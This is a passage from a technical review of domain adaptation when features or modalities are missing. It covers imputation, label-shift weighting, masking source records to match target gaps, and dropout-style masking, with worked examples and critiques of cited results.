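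Imputation adds a further difficulty because the proof by Kirchmeyer and colleagues scores an imputed code against the label belonging to that code, and the person or image behind the code may have a different label. In the regression example, the imputed record is $(-0.3X_2, X_2)$, and a record with those values has the label $0.1X_2 + \nu$. The prediction $0.1X_2$ has a risk of 1 when scored against that label, but 1.9 in the source and 8.38 in target A when scored against the actual labels. The increase comes from not knowing $X_1$, and a bound for missing data should include it.

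Their other bound compares the model with an ideal classifier, adapted to a target with no missing features. It has the form

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ideal}} \;\le\; \kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

for some factor $\kappa$. This limits how bad the ideal classifier can be, given the model's error. It doesn't limit how bad the model can be, so it does not cap the cost of the missing features. In the two-feature problem the ideal classifier makes no errors, and the bound holds even though the model gets everything wrong. A bound in the more useful direction, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}} \le \kappa\,\varepsilon_{\text{ideal}}$, would be false there for every finite $\kappa$. It would need an extra term for the lost information.

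### Where the improvement can come from

At prediction time, the model computes $\hat z_m$ from the observed features alone, so it is a reduced predictor with an unusual internal structure. It can't do better than the best predictor that uses only $x_o$, and any advantage over an ordinary reduced predictor has to come from training.

There is no such advantage in linear regression. Suppose a team fits $Y$ on both features, fits $X_1$ on $X_2$, and combines the two. If it uses the same records throughout, the algebra of least squares makes the resulting slope for $X_2$ identical, in any sample, to the slope from regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ directly.

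The detour does help if the team has many more complete source records without labels. With $n$ labelled records, the direct regression adds about $1.9/n$ to the lowest achievable source risk. If the relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is already known from unlabelled records, the detour adds only about $1/n$, because the missing feature explains much of the variation in $Y$ that the direct regression has to treat as noise. But Kirchmeyer and colleagues assume a fully labelled source, so their model has no extra unlabelled records to use.

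Neural networks can benefit in other ways, because many different networks fit the same training labels. Having to estimate $z_m$ may push the encoder to use aspects of a digit's visible half that it would otherwise ignore. Researchers call inputs available only in training *privileged information*. The extra code may also make the adaptation loss easier to minimise, although in principle it adds nothing to that loss, since the distributions of $\hat z_m$ match automatically once those of $z_o$ do.

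### Results on digits, reviews and adverts

In their digit experiments, Kirchmeyer and colleagues removed half of each target image. One task adapts a model from photographed house numbers (SVHN) to handwritten digits (MNIST), and another from MNIST to handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M).

| Target accuracy | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that ignores the missing half | 45.5% | 29.4% |
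| Joint adaptation and imputation | 53.8% | 57.9% |
| Adaptation with whole digits | 78.0% | 60.8% |

In the first task, the joint model closes about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the simpler model and one given whole digits. In the second, it closes about nine tenths. These shares can't measure recovered information, because both half-digit models receive the same pixels at deployment. Half a digit is evidently enough for at least 57.9% accuracy in the second task, so the simpler model's 29.4% reflects poor training or alignment. A better-tuned version might close much of the gap without imputation.

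The tables also report the "best target accuracy". If that means the best of several runs or training stages, choosing it required target labels. A team without target labels couldn't make the same choice and should expect lower accuracy. The selection probably affects every method, but not necessarily by the same amount, since adversarial training can be unstable.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues also report that joint training helped on Amazon product reviews, another common test for domain adaptation, and on two advertising datasets. The joint model's cross-entropy was 0.389 against 0.397 on one advertising dataset and 0.583 against 0.622 on the other. Lower cross-entropy is better, because it means the predicted probabilities were closer to what happened.

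One of the datasets has a target click rate of 9.7%. Predicting 9.7% for every user would give a cross-entropy of about 0.318, lower than any of these four scores. The comparison is a little unfair, because the modeller doesn't know the target click rate without labels, but it suggests that much of the error comes from predicting the wrong overall rate. Even predicting 24% for every user would give about 0.386, which is also lower than all four. A small number of target labels would be enough to correct the overall rate, and might improve the score more than imputation does.

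In the advertising case, a person who has never visited a merchant's site has no browsing history there to estimate, whereas the missing half of a digit does exist. The generator instead supplies the code of a typical returning visitor with the same general features. This could make the new user look too likely to click, because returning visitors have already shown an interest in the merchant. If the team treated "no history" as the true value of the feature, the target would contain a value that never occurs in the source, and the team could not learn from imputation or weighting how people with that value behave.

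### Missing modalities in a new domain

More recent work on the joint problem mostly concerns whole modalities, which are types of input such as video, sound or depth. *Progressive Modality Cooperation for Multi-Modality Domain Adaptation* (2025) covers targets that lack some of the source's modalities, a setting very close to Kirchmeyer and colleagues'. Its method generates the missing modality for each target record, then passes the real and generated inputs to the recognition model. The generator is trained to account for the difference between domains and to preserve the content that matters for recognition.

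*Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation* (2025) criticises generating whole images because it takes a lot of computation. Its model uses colour, depth and infrared cameras to tell a live face from a photograph or mask. When the depth and infrared images are missing, the model estimates their features from the colour image instead of generating the images. The paper reports that this works better across domains than earlier methods, several of which substitute zeros for the missing data.

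*Towards Multimodal Domain Generalization with Few Labels* (2026) similarly uses networks that translate between video and sound features. With labels for only 5% of the training data and no video at test time, translation beat zero-filling by 7.59% and 5.67%. Estimating the missing features can help in this kind of setting because the model can learn how the modalities relate from the unlabelled training records.

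However, zero-filling is a weak baseline. In the regression example, entering zero for $X_1$ in the complete-data predictor gave a risk of 10, while the reduced predictor's risk was at most 8.38. To show that imputation is useful, a study should compare imputation with a model trained without the missing modality.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, allows something close to that comparison. It tested nine methods on six datasets. It studied domain generalisation, in which the model sees no target data before deployment, so the results do not apply directly to methods that adapt to unlabelled target records. One dataset shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing seven actions. The models trained on two of these groups with both video and sound, then had to recognise the actions in the third group with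 either video or sound missing.

Losing the sound reduced average accuracy by 0.32 to 3.20 percentage points, depending on the method, while losing the video reduced it by 36.50 to 43.93 points. The table gives average accuracy over the three target groups for ordinary training on the pooled source data and for a variant that hides one modality at random in some training records.

| Available at test time | Ordinary training | With randomly hidden modalities |
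|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 68.93% | 68.88% |
| Video only | 67.10% | 68.17% |
| Sound only | 28.54% | 32.68% |

Dong and colleagues also trained a model on sound alone, using a stronger sound encoder. Its accuracy was 28.51%, almost the same as the ordinary model's after it lost the video. So the collapse in accuracy does not come mainly from giving incomplete records to a model that expects complete ones. Either the sound contains little information about these actions, or that information doesn't carry over to a new group. Labels from the target group would be needed to tell which.

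Translating between modalities did not prevent the collapse either. SimMMDG, one of the nine methods, includes a module that does this, but it still lost 41.66 points without video and ended at about 29%, level with ordinary training. This fits the argument that an imputed code can't add information at prediction time.

In some cases, losing a modality helped. Dong and colleagues trained models to judge sentiment in video clips from one dataset and tested them on a Chinese dataset. Removing the text improved accuracy for eight of the nine methods, by up to 3.33 points, and made no difference for the ninth. They suggest that text becomes unreliable when the language changes, whereas sound and video carry over better. If so, imputing the text from the other modalities would restore an input that makes the model less accurate.

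The effect of a missing feature also depends on the method. In one test, models trained under one operating condition had to recognise motor faults under another. Removing the sound raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.17 percentage points. A method called MBCD was the most accurate with both vibration and sound, at 63.33%, but fell to 16.16% without sound, about the same as guessing among the motor's six states. A team that chose its method by accuracy on complete target records would therefore have picked the one that failed worst when sound was missing.

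### Correcting for label shift before imputing

The methods so far require the relation between missing and observed features to stay the same across domains, at least for codes. In *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) show that this relation changes under label shift and that a modeller can correct for the change. Here the missing data are in the sources, each of which may lack some modalities. The target has every modality but no labels. One reference modality, such as structured health records, is present in every domain.

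Suppose 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a cough, and an X-ray shows a shadow in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Cough and shadow are independent given disease status. In the source, 10% of patients are ill, so 25% of those with a cough are ill and 27.5% of them have a shadow. In the target, half the patients are ill, so 75% of those with a cough are ill and 62.5% have a shadow. The rates of cough and shadow among ill and healthy patients are the same in both domains, but an imputer trained on the source would underestimate the frequency of shadows among target patients with a cough by more than half.

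The remedy is to first estimate the share of ill patients in the target. By the same calculation as in the smoking example, the target's cough rate of 40% gives a share of 50%. Each ill source patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each healthy one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. After weighting, 62.5% of source patients with a cough have a shadow, as in the target.

Wang and colleagues follow the same order with many features:

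1. They estimate the distribution of outcomes in the target from the reference modality and weight the labelled source records to match it.
2. In the target, they find the combinations of features from the reference and the other modalities that are most strongly correlated.
3. In each source, they use weighted regressions to map the available modalities onto these combinations.
4. They estimate how strongly each value of the combined features points to each outcome, and apply this to the target.

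They report better calibration and stable predictions in simulations and in kidney cancer data. The method doesn't impute a block that the whole target lacks, but its weights would also work for that, as the X-ray example shows. The weights depend on the assumption that the distribution of the features given the outcome is the same everywhere. This assumption generally fails under covariate shift, as in the regression example.

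### Learning the relation from complete target records

If some target records are complete, a model can learn the relation between the modalities from the target itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* for a deployed model that no longer has access to the source data. The model receives a stream of unlabelled records, some with both modalities and others with only one.

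Their method estimates the code that the model would have computed from both modalities together. For each category, it fits a joint normal distribution to this combined code $z_F$ and the code $z_1$ of a single modality, using the complete records in the stream. When a record has only the one modality, the estimate of the combined code is the conditional mean

$$\hat z_F = \mu_F + \Sigma_{F1}\,\Sigma_{1}^{-1}(z_1 - \mu_1),$$

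where the $\mu$ are means, $\Sigma_1$ is the covariance matrix of $z_1$, and $\Sigma_{F1}$ contains its covariances with $z_F$. The method keeps updating these quantities as new records arrive.

This is conditional-mean imputation with coefficients from the target, which gave the best possible slope in the regression example. The estimates are less reliable with real data because the stream has no labels, so the method has to rely on predicted categories. If the shift makes those predictions wrong, the distributions for each category will be wrong too.

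When one modality is missing, the other may also be corrupted. *Smoothing the Shift* (2025) tests adaptation on video clips with both problems, a condition called "Mix". In that case, a model trained on complete, clean records would learn how the modalities normally relate, but not how to interpret the corrupted one.

The advertiser has no complete records of new users, so it can't use Li and colleagues' approach. The approach also requires the complete records to resemble the incomplete ones, which they won't if, for instance, they come from a camera that fails mostly at night.

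## How can training data be altered to match the gaps seen at deployment?

When some target records are missing values, a team can delete values from its source records to match those gaps, then train on the result. This works best under a pure missingness shift, where only the masking changes and the joint distribution of features and labels stays the same. How to delete the values depends on whether missing values can be told apart from true zeros in the data.

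### With indicators, only the mix of masks changes

As noted earlier, adding the mask to the features can turn missingness shift into covariate shift. The proof by Zhou and colleagues assumes that the mask depends at most on features that are always observed. Write $\tilde x$ for the stored record, $\xi$ for its mask and $x_c$ for the features that are always observed. To find how often a record occurs together with a label $y$, we add up all the complete records $x$ that could have produced it:

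$$p(y, \tilde x, \xi) = \sum_{x \,\text{consistent with}\, (\tilde x,\, \xi)} p(\xi \mid x, y)\; p(x, y).$$

By assumption, $p(\xi \mid x, y)$ equals $p(\xi \mid x_c)$. Every complete record in the sum has the same $x_c$, so this factor moves outside. Dividing by the total over all labels then cancels it:

$$p(y \mid \tilde x, \xi) = \frac{\sum_x p(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \sum_x p(x, y')}.$$

Only the joint distribution of complete records and labels remains, and it is the same in both domains. The proof also covers masks that are independent of everything, since $x_c$ can be empty.

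The cancellation requires only that $p(\xi \mid x, y)$ have the same value for all the labels and complete records in the sum. It therefore works even when the mask depends on a feature that is sometimes missing, as long as that feature is observed whenever it affects the mask. For example, a clinic might order a second test only after seeing a high result on the first, and skip the first test for some patients at random. The proof fails if the mask depends on the label or on a hidden value, because the factor then can't be moved outside the sum. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024) examines when predictions stay reliable as missingness changes, and tests how well several common methods perform under such changes.

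Under covariate shift, the source may lack some of the target's masks. If the source records are more complete than the target's, the team can create those masks by deleting values.

### Without indicators, zeros change their meaning

Now suppose that the database stores every missing value as zero. Zhou and colleagues study a simple version of this problem, in which feature $j$ goes missing with a fixed, unknown probability $m_j$, independently of everything else. If a feature is truly nonzero in a share $q$ of records, then the share of stored zeros that hide a nonzero value is

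$$\frac{mq}{1 - q + mq}.$$

This share depends on $m$, so the right prediction for a stored zero changes with the missingness rate.

In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have diabetes. A complication affects 20% of patients with diabetes and 5% of those without it. Diabetes is recorded for 40% of all patients in the source data and 30% in the target data.

| | Share of source patients | Risk in source | Share of target patients | Risk in target |
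|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes recorded | 40% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| No diabetes recorded | 60% | 7.5% | 70% | 9.3% |

As with the vaccination records, the risk behind a stored zero rises, so this is not covariate shift on the stored features.

### Estimating how much to mask

The team can't estimate the missingness rates from the stored data. A source that records diabetes for 40% of patients could have a true rate of 50% and miss a fifth of the cases, or have a true rate of 40% and miss none. But the team doesn't need the rates themselves. The stored share of nonzero values is $(1-m)q$, and $q$ is the same in both domains, so it cancels from the ratio:

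$$\frac{p_T(\tilde x_j \neq 0)}{p_S(\tilde x_j \neq 0)} = \frac{1 - m_j^T}{1 - m_j^S} = 1 - r_j, \qquad r_j = \frac{m_j^T - m_j^S}{1 - m_j^S}.$$

Zhou and colleagues call $r_j$ the relative missingness rate. In the example, $1 - r$ is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so the team should delete a quarter of the recorded diagnoses from the source. Per 100 patients, this moves 10 people, two of whom have a complication, from the group with a recorded diagnosis to the group without one. The group without one then has 6.5 complications among 70 patients, or 9.3%, as in the target.

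This works because a value survives both the original gaps and the added ones with probability $(1 - m_j^S)(1 - r_j) = 1 - m_j^T$. The altered source records therefore have the same distribution as labelled target records, and the team can train any model on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each feature, compute the share of nonzero values in the source and in the target, and take $r_j$ as one minus the ratio of target to source.
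2. Replace any negative $r_j$ with zero.
3. In every source record, set each nonzero value to zero with probability $r_j$, independently for each record and feature.
4. Train a predictor on the altered records.

Random masking also regularises a linear model, but its purpose here is to match a particular target.

Step 2 is a stopgap for features with fewer gaps in the target than in the source. Suppose we swap the clinics, so the source records diabetes for 30% of patients and the target for 40%. Then $r = 1 - 0.40/0.30 = -1/3$. The team would have to turn 10 of every 70 zeros back into diagnoses, but the data don't show which ones. Setting the negative rate to zero leaves too many gaps in the source data, and the predictor still gives 9.3% instead of the correct 7.5%.

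The information needed for the right prediction is nevertheless there. Zhou and colleagues prove that the target distribution is identifiable whatever the sign of $r_j$, provided that the source doesn't miss any feature entirely:

$$\tilde p_T(x, y) = \sum_{z} \tilde p_S(z, y) \prod_{j:\, z_j \neq 0} \begin{cases} 1 - r_j & \text{if } x_j \neq 0, \\ r_j & \text{if } x_j = 0. \end{cases}$$

The sum runs over the stored records $z$ that become $x$ when some of their values change to zero. A negative $r_j$ can't be a masking probability, but the formula still works by subtraction. In the swapped example, 6 of the 30 recorded diabetics (20%) have a complication. The 10 diabetics to be removed from the other group have the same risk, so they account for 2 of its 6.5 complications. Removing them leaves 4.5 complications among 60 patients, or 7.5%.

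The accuracy of the estimate of $r_j$ depends on how many nonzero values the team has. A bound by Zhou and colleagues implies that, with 10,000 records from each domain, the estimate of 0.25 in the clinic example is within 0.065 of the truth with 95% probability. The bound is conservative, since the standard error is about 0.015. With the same number of records, a rare feature that is nonzero in 1% of source records and 0.75% of target records has a standard error of about 0.11, so the team could barely tell whether to mask it.

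### An adjustment for linear models

A linear model needs only averages, so the team can correct it in both directions without producing individual records. The best linear predictor for the target has the coefficients

$$\beta_T = E_T[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]^{-1}\, E_T[\tilde x\, y].$$

Unlabelled target records give the first factor. The second needs labels, but masking a feature completely at random multiplies its average product with the label by $1 - m_j$. Therefore

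$$E_T[\tilde x_j\, y] = (1 - m_j^T)\,E[x_j\, y] = \frac{1 - m_j^T}{1 - m_j^S}\, E_S[\tilde x_j\, y] = (1 - r_j)\, E_S[\tilde x_j\, y],$$

which gives

$$\beta_T = E_T[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]^{-1}\big((1 - r) \odot E_S[\tilde x\, y]\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues print $r$ instead of $1 - r$ in this formula and in the matching algorithm, but the derivation in their appendix gives the ratio above, which is $1 - r$. The printed version also fails a simple check: if nothing has shifted, $r$ is zero and so is every coefficient.

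The source provides a second estimate of the matrix $E_T[\tilde x \tilde x^\top]$. Its off-diagonal entries are the source entries multiplied by $(1 - r_i)(1 - r_j)$, because both values have to survive. Its diagonal entries are multiplied by $1 - r_i$ only, because a value has to survive just once to be squared. The algorithm is:

1. Estimate $r_j$ for each feature from the shares of nonzero values.
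2. Estimate the matrix from the target records and again from the rescaled source records.
3. Average the two estimates, weighting each by its number of records.
4. Multiply each source average $E_S[\tilde x_j\, y]$ by $1 - r_j$ and solve for the coefficients.

Even with the right coefficients, the result is only the best linear predictor. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues) shows that the best predictor from incomplete records is generally not linear, even when the label is a linear function of the complete records.

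### Results when only the missingness changes

The first simulation by Zhou and colleagues has two redundant features, both copies of the same yes/no variable that determines the label. The source misses 90% of the first feature's values and 10% of the second's, and the target does the opposite. If the label has no noise, the best linear predictor in the source is

$$0.09 + 0.1\,\tilde x_1 + 0.9\,\tilde x_2,$$

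which relies on the feature that the target mostly lacks. Here $1 - r$ is 9 for the first feature and 1/9 for the second, and the adjustment swaps the two slopes.

In the second simulation, "confounded features", one feature affects both the other feature and the label. Three other tests use real features from public datasets on income, bank marketing and thyroid disease, with artificial gaps and an artificial label that is a linear function of the complete features. In one version, the target domain has more gaps than the source in every feature. In the other, Zhou and colleagues draw the two domains' rates of missing values independently, from 0% to 90%. The table gives the mean squared error of linear models divided by the variance of the label, so a model that always predicts the mean scores about 1.

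| Data | No adjustment | Linear adjustment | Masking | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant features | 1.259 | 0.186 | 0.473 | 0.178 |
| Confounded features | 1.103 | 0.209 | 0.492 | 0.206 |
| Income, more gaps in target | 0.437 | 0.422 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Bank, more gaps in target | 0.371 | 0.339 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Thyroid, more gaps in target | 0.350 | 0.316 | 0.293 | 0.298 |
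| Income, independent rates | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| Bank, independent rates | 0.480 | 0.442 | 0.459 | 0.433 |
| Thyroid, independent rates | 0.320 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.251 |

Adjustment helps in every row, but the gains are large only in the two simulations, where the missingness rates are almost reversed. With real features, it reduces the error by 2% to 16%. Masking does as well as training on target labels when the target has more missing values, as the theory predicts, but usually does worse otherwise.

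The figures for the redundant features don't fit the simulation as described. The paper gives the label noise a variance of 1 and the yes/no variable a variance of 0.25, so no predictor could score below 0.8. Without noise, the formulas give 1.23 for the unadjusted model and 0.18 for the one trained on target labels, close to the reported values. The experiment probably used much less noise than the paper states.

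This example also exaggerates the need to adapt. If either feature is nonzero, the underlying variable must be 1. If both are zero, the variable equals 1 in 8.3% of cases in both the source and the target, because the chance of losing both copies is 0.1 × 0.9 in each. Covariate shift therefore holds for the stored features, and the linear model fails only because it cannot represent "either one is nonzero." Unadjusted boosted trees had an error of 0.166, the same as trees trained on target labels, and masking raised their error to 0.425 by deleting most of the second feature.

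The confounded features are a fairer test because their stored zeros change meaning between the source and the target. About 47% of the first feature's zeros replace a nonzero value in the source, compared with 9% in the target. Unadjusted boosted trees scored 0.475 and an unadjusted neural network scored 0.321, both worse than the adjusted linear model. For nonlinear models on the real features, masking with negative rates set to zero gave mixed results. On the thyroid data with independent rates, it reduced the neural network's error from 0.303 to 0.272 but increased the boosted trees' error from 0.352 to 0.381.

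### Two hospitals that differ in more than their records

Zhou and colleagues also tried both methods on intensive-care records from two American hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The task was to predict death within 48 hours, which happened to about 10% of patients at each hospital. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for linear models.

| Trained in | Used in | No adjustment | Linear adjustment | Masking | Trained on target labels |
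|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 | Hospital 1 | 0.593 | 0.540 | 0.555 | 0.713 |
| Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | 0.576 | 0.556 | 0.511 | 0.601 |

Adjustment made the predictions worse in both directions. Several of the confidence intervals overlap, but the fall to 0.511 is clear, and the linear adjustment roughly tripled the squared error, from 0.143 to 0.439 in Hospital 1 and from 0.122 to 0.373 in Hospital 2. The unadjusted models were already a poor starting point, because their squared error was higher than that of a constant prediction, which would score about 0.09.

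Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differ in their patients as well as in their record-keeping, which is the joint problem. The share of nonzero values is then a ratio of two products,

$$\frac{p_T(\tilde x_j \neq 0)}{p_S(\tilde x_j \neq 0)} = \frac{(1 - m_j^T)\, q_j^T}{(1 - m_j^S)\, q_j^S},$$

and the method attributes any change in $q_j$ to missing values. For example, 14.1% of the patients in Hospital 1 and 7.1% of those in Hospital 2 are recorded as African American. The likeliest explanation is that the hospitals serve different populations. But the ratio is 0.506, so a team adapting from Hospital 1 to Hospital 2 would delete this entry for about half of the African American patients in its training data. Similarly, the share of patients in a neurological unit rises from 19.4% to 31.5%, which the method would interpret as better record-keeping.

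Many of the other features record whether a measurement fell in a particular range, such as a fluid intake between 100 and 150 ml. A zero for one of these features often means that the patient's value was in another range.

The regression example gives the same kind of error. Suppose the target stores every $X_1$ as zero. The method sets $r_1 = 1$, deletes $X_1$ from the source and fits the reduced predictor, which has a slope of 0.1. The linear adjustment divides the source's average product of $X_2$ and $Y$, which is 1, by the variance of $X_2$ in the target, which is 18, to get a slope of 1/18. This slope is best for target B, but in target A, where the best slope is 0.5, it raises the risk from the reduced predictor's 8.38 to 9.06.

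Here, the team could have seen from the two estimates of the matrix that more than missingness had changed. $X_2$ has no gaps in either domain, so its variance couldn't have risen from 10 to 18 under a pure missingness shift. For features with gaps, the team can check whether pairs of nonzero values have become rarer by the factor $(1 - r_i)(1 - r_j)$, and whether the nonzero values have kept the same distribution. These checks can reveal a change in the population but can't rule one out. For example, any change in the frequency of a single yes/no feature is consistent with a missingness shift or the reverse of one.

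The method is best suited to a sudden change in clerical practice at one institution, where the patients before and after the change are similar and the new policy applies to everyone.

### Learning where to put the gaps

If missingness indicators are available, a neural network can learn which values to delete. Ouyang and Key (2021) developed such a method in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization in the Presence of Distribution and Missingness Shift*. Their work followed a Bloomberg project that trained a model on companies that report their carbon emissions and used it to estimate the emissions of companies that don't. The non-reporting companies lack many more of the model's roughly 1,000 features.

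Their method compares source and target records by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel $k$ scores how similar two records are, and the squared MMD is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity between them. For $n$ source records $x_i$ and $n'$ target records $z_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i, x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{n'^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(z_j, z_{j'}) - \frac{2}{n n'}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j), \qquad k(x, z) = e^{-|x - z|^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

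Suppose the source values are 0 and 1, the target values are 1 and 2, and $\sigma = 1$. The average similarity is 0.803 within each group and 0.587 between the groups, so the squared MMD is 2 × 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43. With this kernel, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The *bandwidth* $\sigma$ sets the scale of the differences the MMD detects, and Ouyang and Key combine six bandwidths from 1 to 32. Unlike the adversarial loss in the previous section, the MMD doesn't require a discriminator.

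The *masker* is a network that takes a source record with its indicators and outputs a new mask. It is trained to minimise the MMD between the masked source records and the target records, comparing values and indicators together. Gradient-based training can't smoothly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so during training the masker outputs numbers very close to zero or one. Any model, including a tree-based one, can then learn from the masked records.

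Because the masker takes the whole record as input, it can learn patterns of gaps that depend on the record's values. Ouyang and Key tested this on handwritten digits. They left the training images intact but removed the bottom 12 rows of pixels from test images of 1, 4, 5 and 7, and the right-hand 12 columns from test images of all other digits.

| Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 87.3% |
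| A block of fixed size erased at random | 93.4% |
| A block of random size erased at random | 95.0% |
| Masked by the masker | 97.2% |
| Masked by the true rule | 98.7% |

Some of the masker's advantage may come from the test's design, because the missing side of an image reveals which group the digit belongs to, and a model trained with the right masks can use that information.

Like the masking procedure for zeros, the masker can only add gaps. Ouyang and Key recommend it for features with few missing values in training and many more at deployment.

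### Treating both shifts at once

For distribution shift without extra gaps, Ouyang and Key use a representation penalty, which is another version of the adaptation loss in the previous section. It adds $\lambda$ times the squared MMD between source and target codes to the prediction error on source records. The hybrid model combines the penalty with the masker, and each training step has three parts:

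1. The masker deletes values from a batch of source records.
2. An update to the masker reduces the MMD between the masked source records and the target records.
3. An update to the encoder and predictor reduces the source prediction error and the MMD between the codes.

Ouyang and Key compared the methods on three datasets and averaged ten runs. Kernel mean matching is a form of importance weighting, and DAN is an earlier network that applies an MMD penalty to several layers.

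| Method | Simulated data (mean squared error) | Bike rentals (root mean squared error) | Payment fraud (area under ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.68 | 116.2 | 86.29% |
| Kernel mean matching | 17.67 | 116.5 | Not feasible |
| DAN | 0.75 | 106.3 | 85.91% |
| Representation penalty | 2.30 | 107.7 | 86.44% |
| Masker | 2.57 | 106.1 | 87.25% |
| Hybrid | 0.33 | 98.7 | 87.22% |

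In the simulated data, the label depends on a precise feature $X_1$ and a noisier feature $X_2$. In the test data, $X_1$ is missing when its true value lies between −3.5 and 0, and about 1 too low when its true value lies between 0 and 3.5. A good method should use $X_2$ instead of $X_1$ in both ranges. The hybrid's error is close to 0.18, the error of the function that generated the data.

The second change, like the recalibrated instrument in target C, is not a covariate shift, but here an unaffected second feature is available. This may be why matching codes works so well, and the result gives little evidence about a population whose features have really changed. Ouyang and Key also chose $\lambda$ for this dataset by picking the best-performing model. If they measured performance on the test data, they used labels that a deployed system wouldn't have.

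The bike data have a more natural shift. The models were trained on hourly rentals in Washington between March and November 2011 and predicted rentals for the following December to March. Three of those months never occur in the training data, so the month is treated as missing in their test records. The masker learned to delete the month from most training records but to keep more of the March entries, since March is the only month in both periods. The hybrid had 15% less error than the ordinary network. Kernel mean matching gave no improvement, which Ouyang and Key attribute to test records outside the range of the training data.

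In the fraud data, the missingness shift is mild. The masker gained about one percentage point, and adding the representation penalty made no difference.

### When the masker explains a population change as gaps

Matching the target's records perfectly does not guarantee the right masks. Suppose again that half the patients in the source have diabetes, but now every source record is complete. In the target, 30% of records show diabetes, 50% show no diabetes and 20% are blank. The masker can reproduce these shares exactly by deleting the entry for 40% of diabetics and nobody else. A predictor trained on the result will treat every patient with a blank entry as diabetic and predict a 20% risk of complications for them.

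But the target population may have fewer diabetics. If 37.5% of its patients have diabetes and a random 20% of entries are blank, the stored records look the same. The right prediction for a blank is then 0.375 × 20% + 0.625 × 5%, or 10.6%. The representation penalty can't correct the error, because the masked source records already match the target.

If the team knows that the blanks are random, it can correct the two shifts in order. Of the target's 80 completed entries, 30 show diabetes, so the population share is 37.5%. The team weights diabetics in the source by 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 and the others by 0.625/0.5 = 1.25, then deletes a random 20% of entries. The weighted, masked records give the right prediction for a blank. With several incomplete features, the weights must reflect the joint distribution of the complete features, which is harder to estimate from records with gaps.

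Without such knowledge, the team needs labelled records with realistic gaps. Ouyang and Key constructed some for the carbon project using companies that did not report emissions in one year but did in the next. They applied the first year's gaps to the second year's data, for which they had labels. On this test, a tree-based model trained with the masker's gaps was considerably more accurate than one trained with gaps copied at random from non-reporting companies in the same industry. The test still leaves out companies that never report, and their emissions may differ from those of companies that eventually do. The masker is also fitted to one target group of companies, so it would need to be retrained for a new group with different gaps.

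## How can a model be trained when the pattern of gaps is not known in advance?

The masking methods in the previous section copy the gaps in one set of target records. A team that has no target records yet, or that wants to use one model at many sites, can instead train the model to handle many patterns of gaps. The simplest way is to hide features at random during training.

### Random masking as a penalty on large weights

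Suppose we train a linear model with squared error. Each time it receives a record, we set each feature to zero with probability $q$, independently, and divide the surviving values by $1-q$ so that every input keeps its average. Each input $x_j$ is then multiplied by a random factor $s_j$, which is 0 with probability $q$ and $1/(1-q)$ otherwise. The factor has mean 1 and variance

$$\frac{1}{1-q} - 1 = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

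The expected squared error on a record is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. The factors are independent, so their variances add up:

$$E_s\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j s_j x_j\big)^2\Big] = \big(y - \textstyle\sum_j w_j x_j\big)^2 + \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2 .$$

Averaged over all records, this is the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,E[x_j^2]$.

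Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, use such formulas to train on infinitely many corrupted copies of the data without generating any. They do this to reduce overfitting and to prepare for features that disappear in use, as when a search engine drops a feature that takes too long to compute. Their printed solution for random deletion contains the factor $q(1-q)$, but the variance in their table leads to $q/(1-q)$, which is also the result in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021). At $q = 0.5$, the printed factor would make the penalty four times too small.

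Dropout randomly hides inputs or internal units. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that for linear regression, this amounts to ridge regression on features rescaled to the same size. This equivalence doesn't carry over to deep networks, where the penalty dropout imposes depends on the labels and can even be negative, according to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016).

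In the regression example, $E[X_1^2]$ is 1 and $E[X_2^2]$ is 10, so masking at $q = 0.5$ adds a penalty of $w_1^2 + 10w_2^2$. This penalty is 19 for the complete-data predictor $3X_1 + X_2$, whereas always predicting zero has a total loss of only 2. With the penalty, the best weights are 3/31 for $X_1$ and 2/31 for $X_2$, or about 0.10 and 0.06. The table compares this model with the earlier ones when zero is entered for a missing $X_1$.

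| Predictor | Source, complete | Source, $X_1$ missing | Target, complete | Target, $X_1$ missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data: $3X_1 + X_2$ | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Trained with 10% masking | 1.46 | 2.44 | 5.02 | 6.01 |
| Trained with 50% masking | 1.88 | 1.91 | 8.89 | 8.91 |
| Reduced predictor: $0.1X_2$ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.38 | 8.38 |

With 50% masking, losing $X_1$ in the source raises the risk by only 0.03, as intended. But this is because the model hardly uses its inputs, and it is barely better than predicting the mean.

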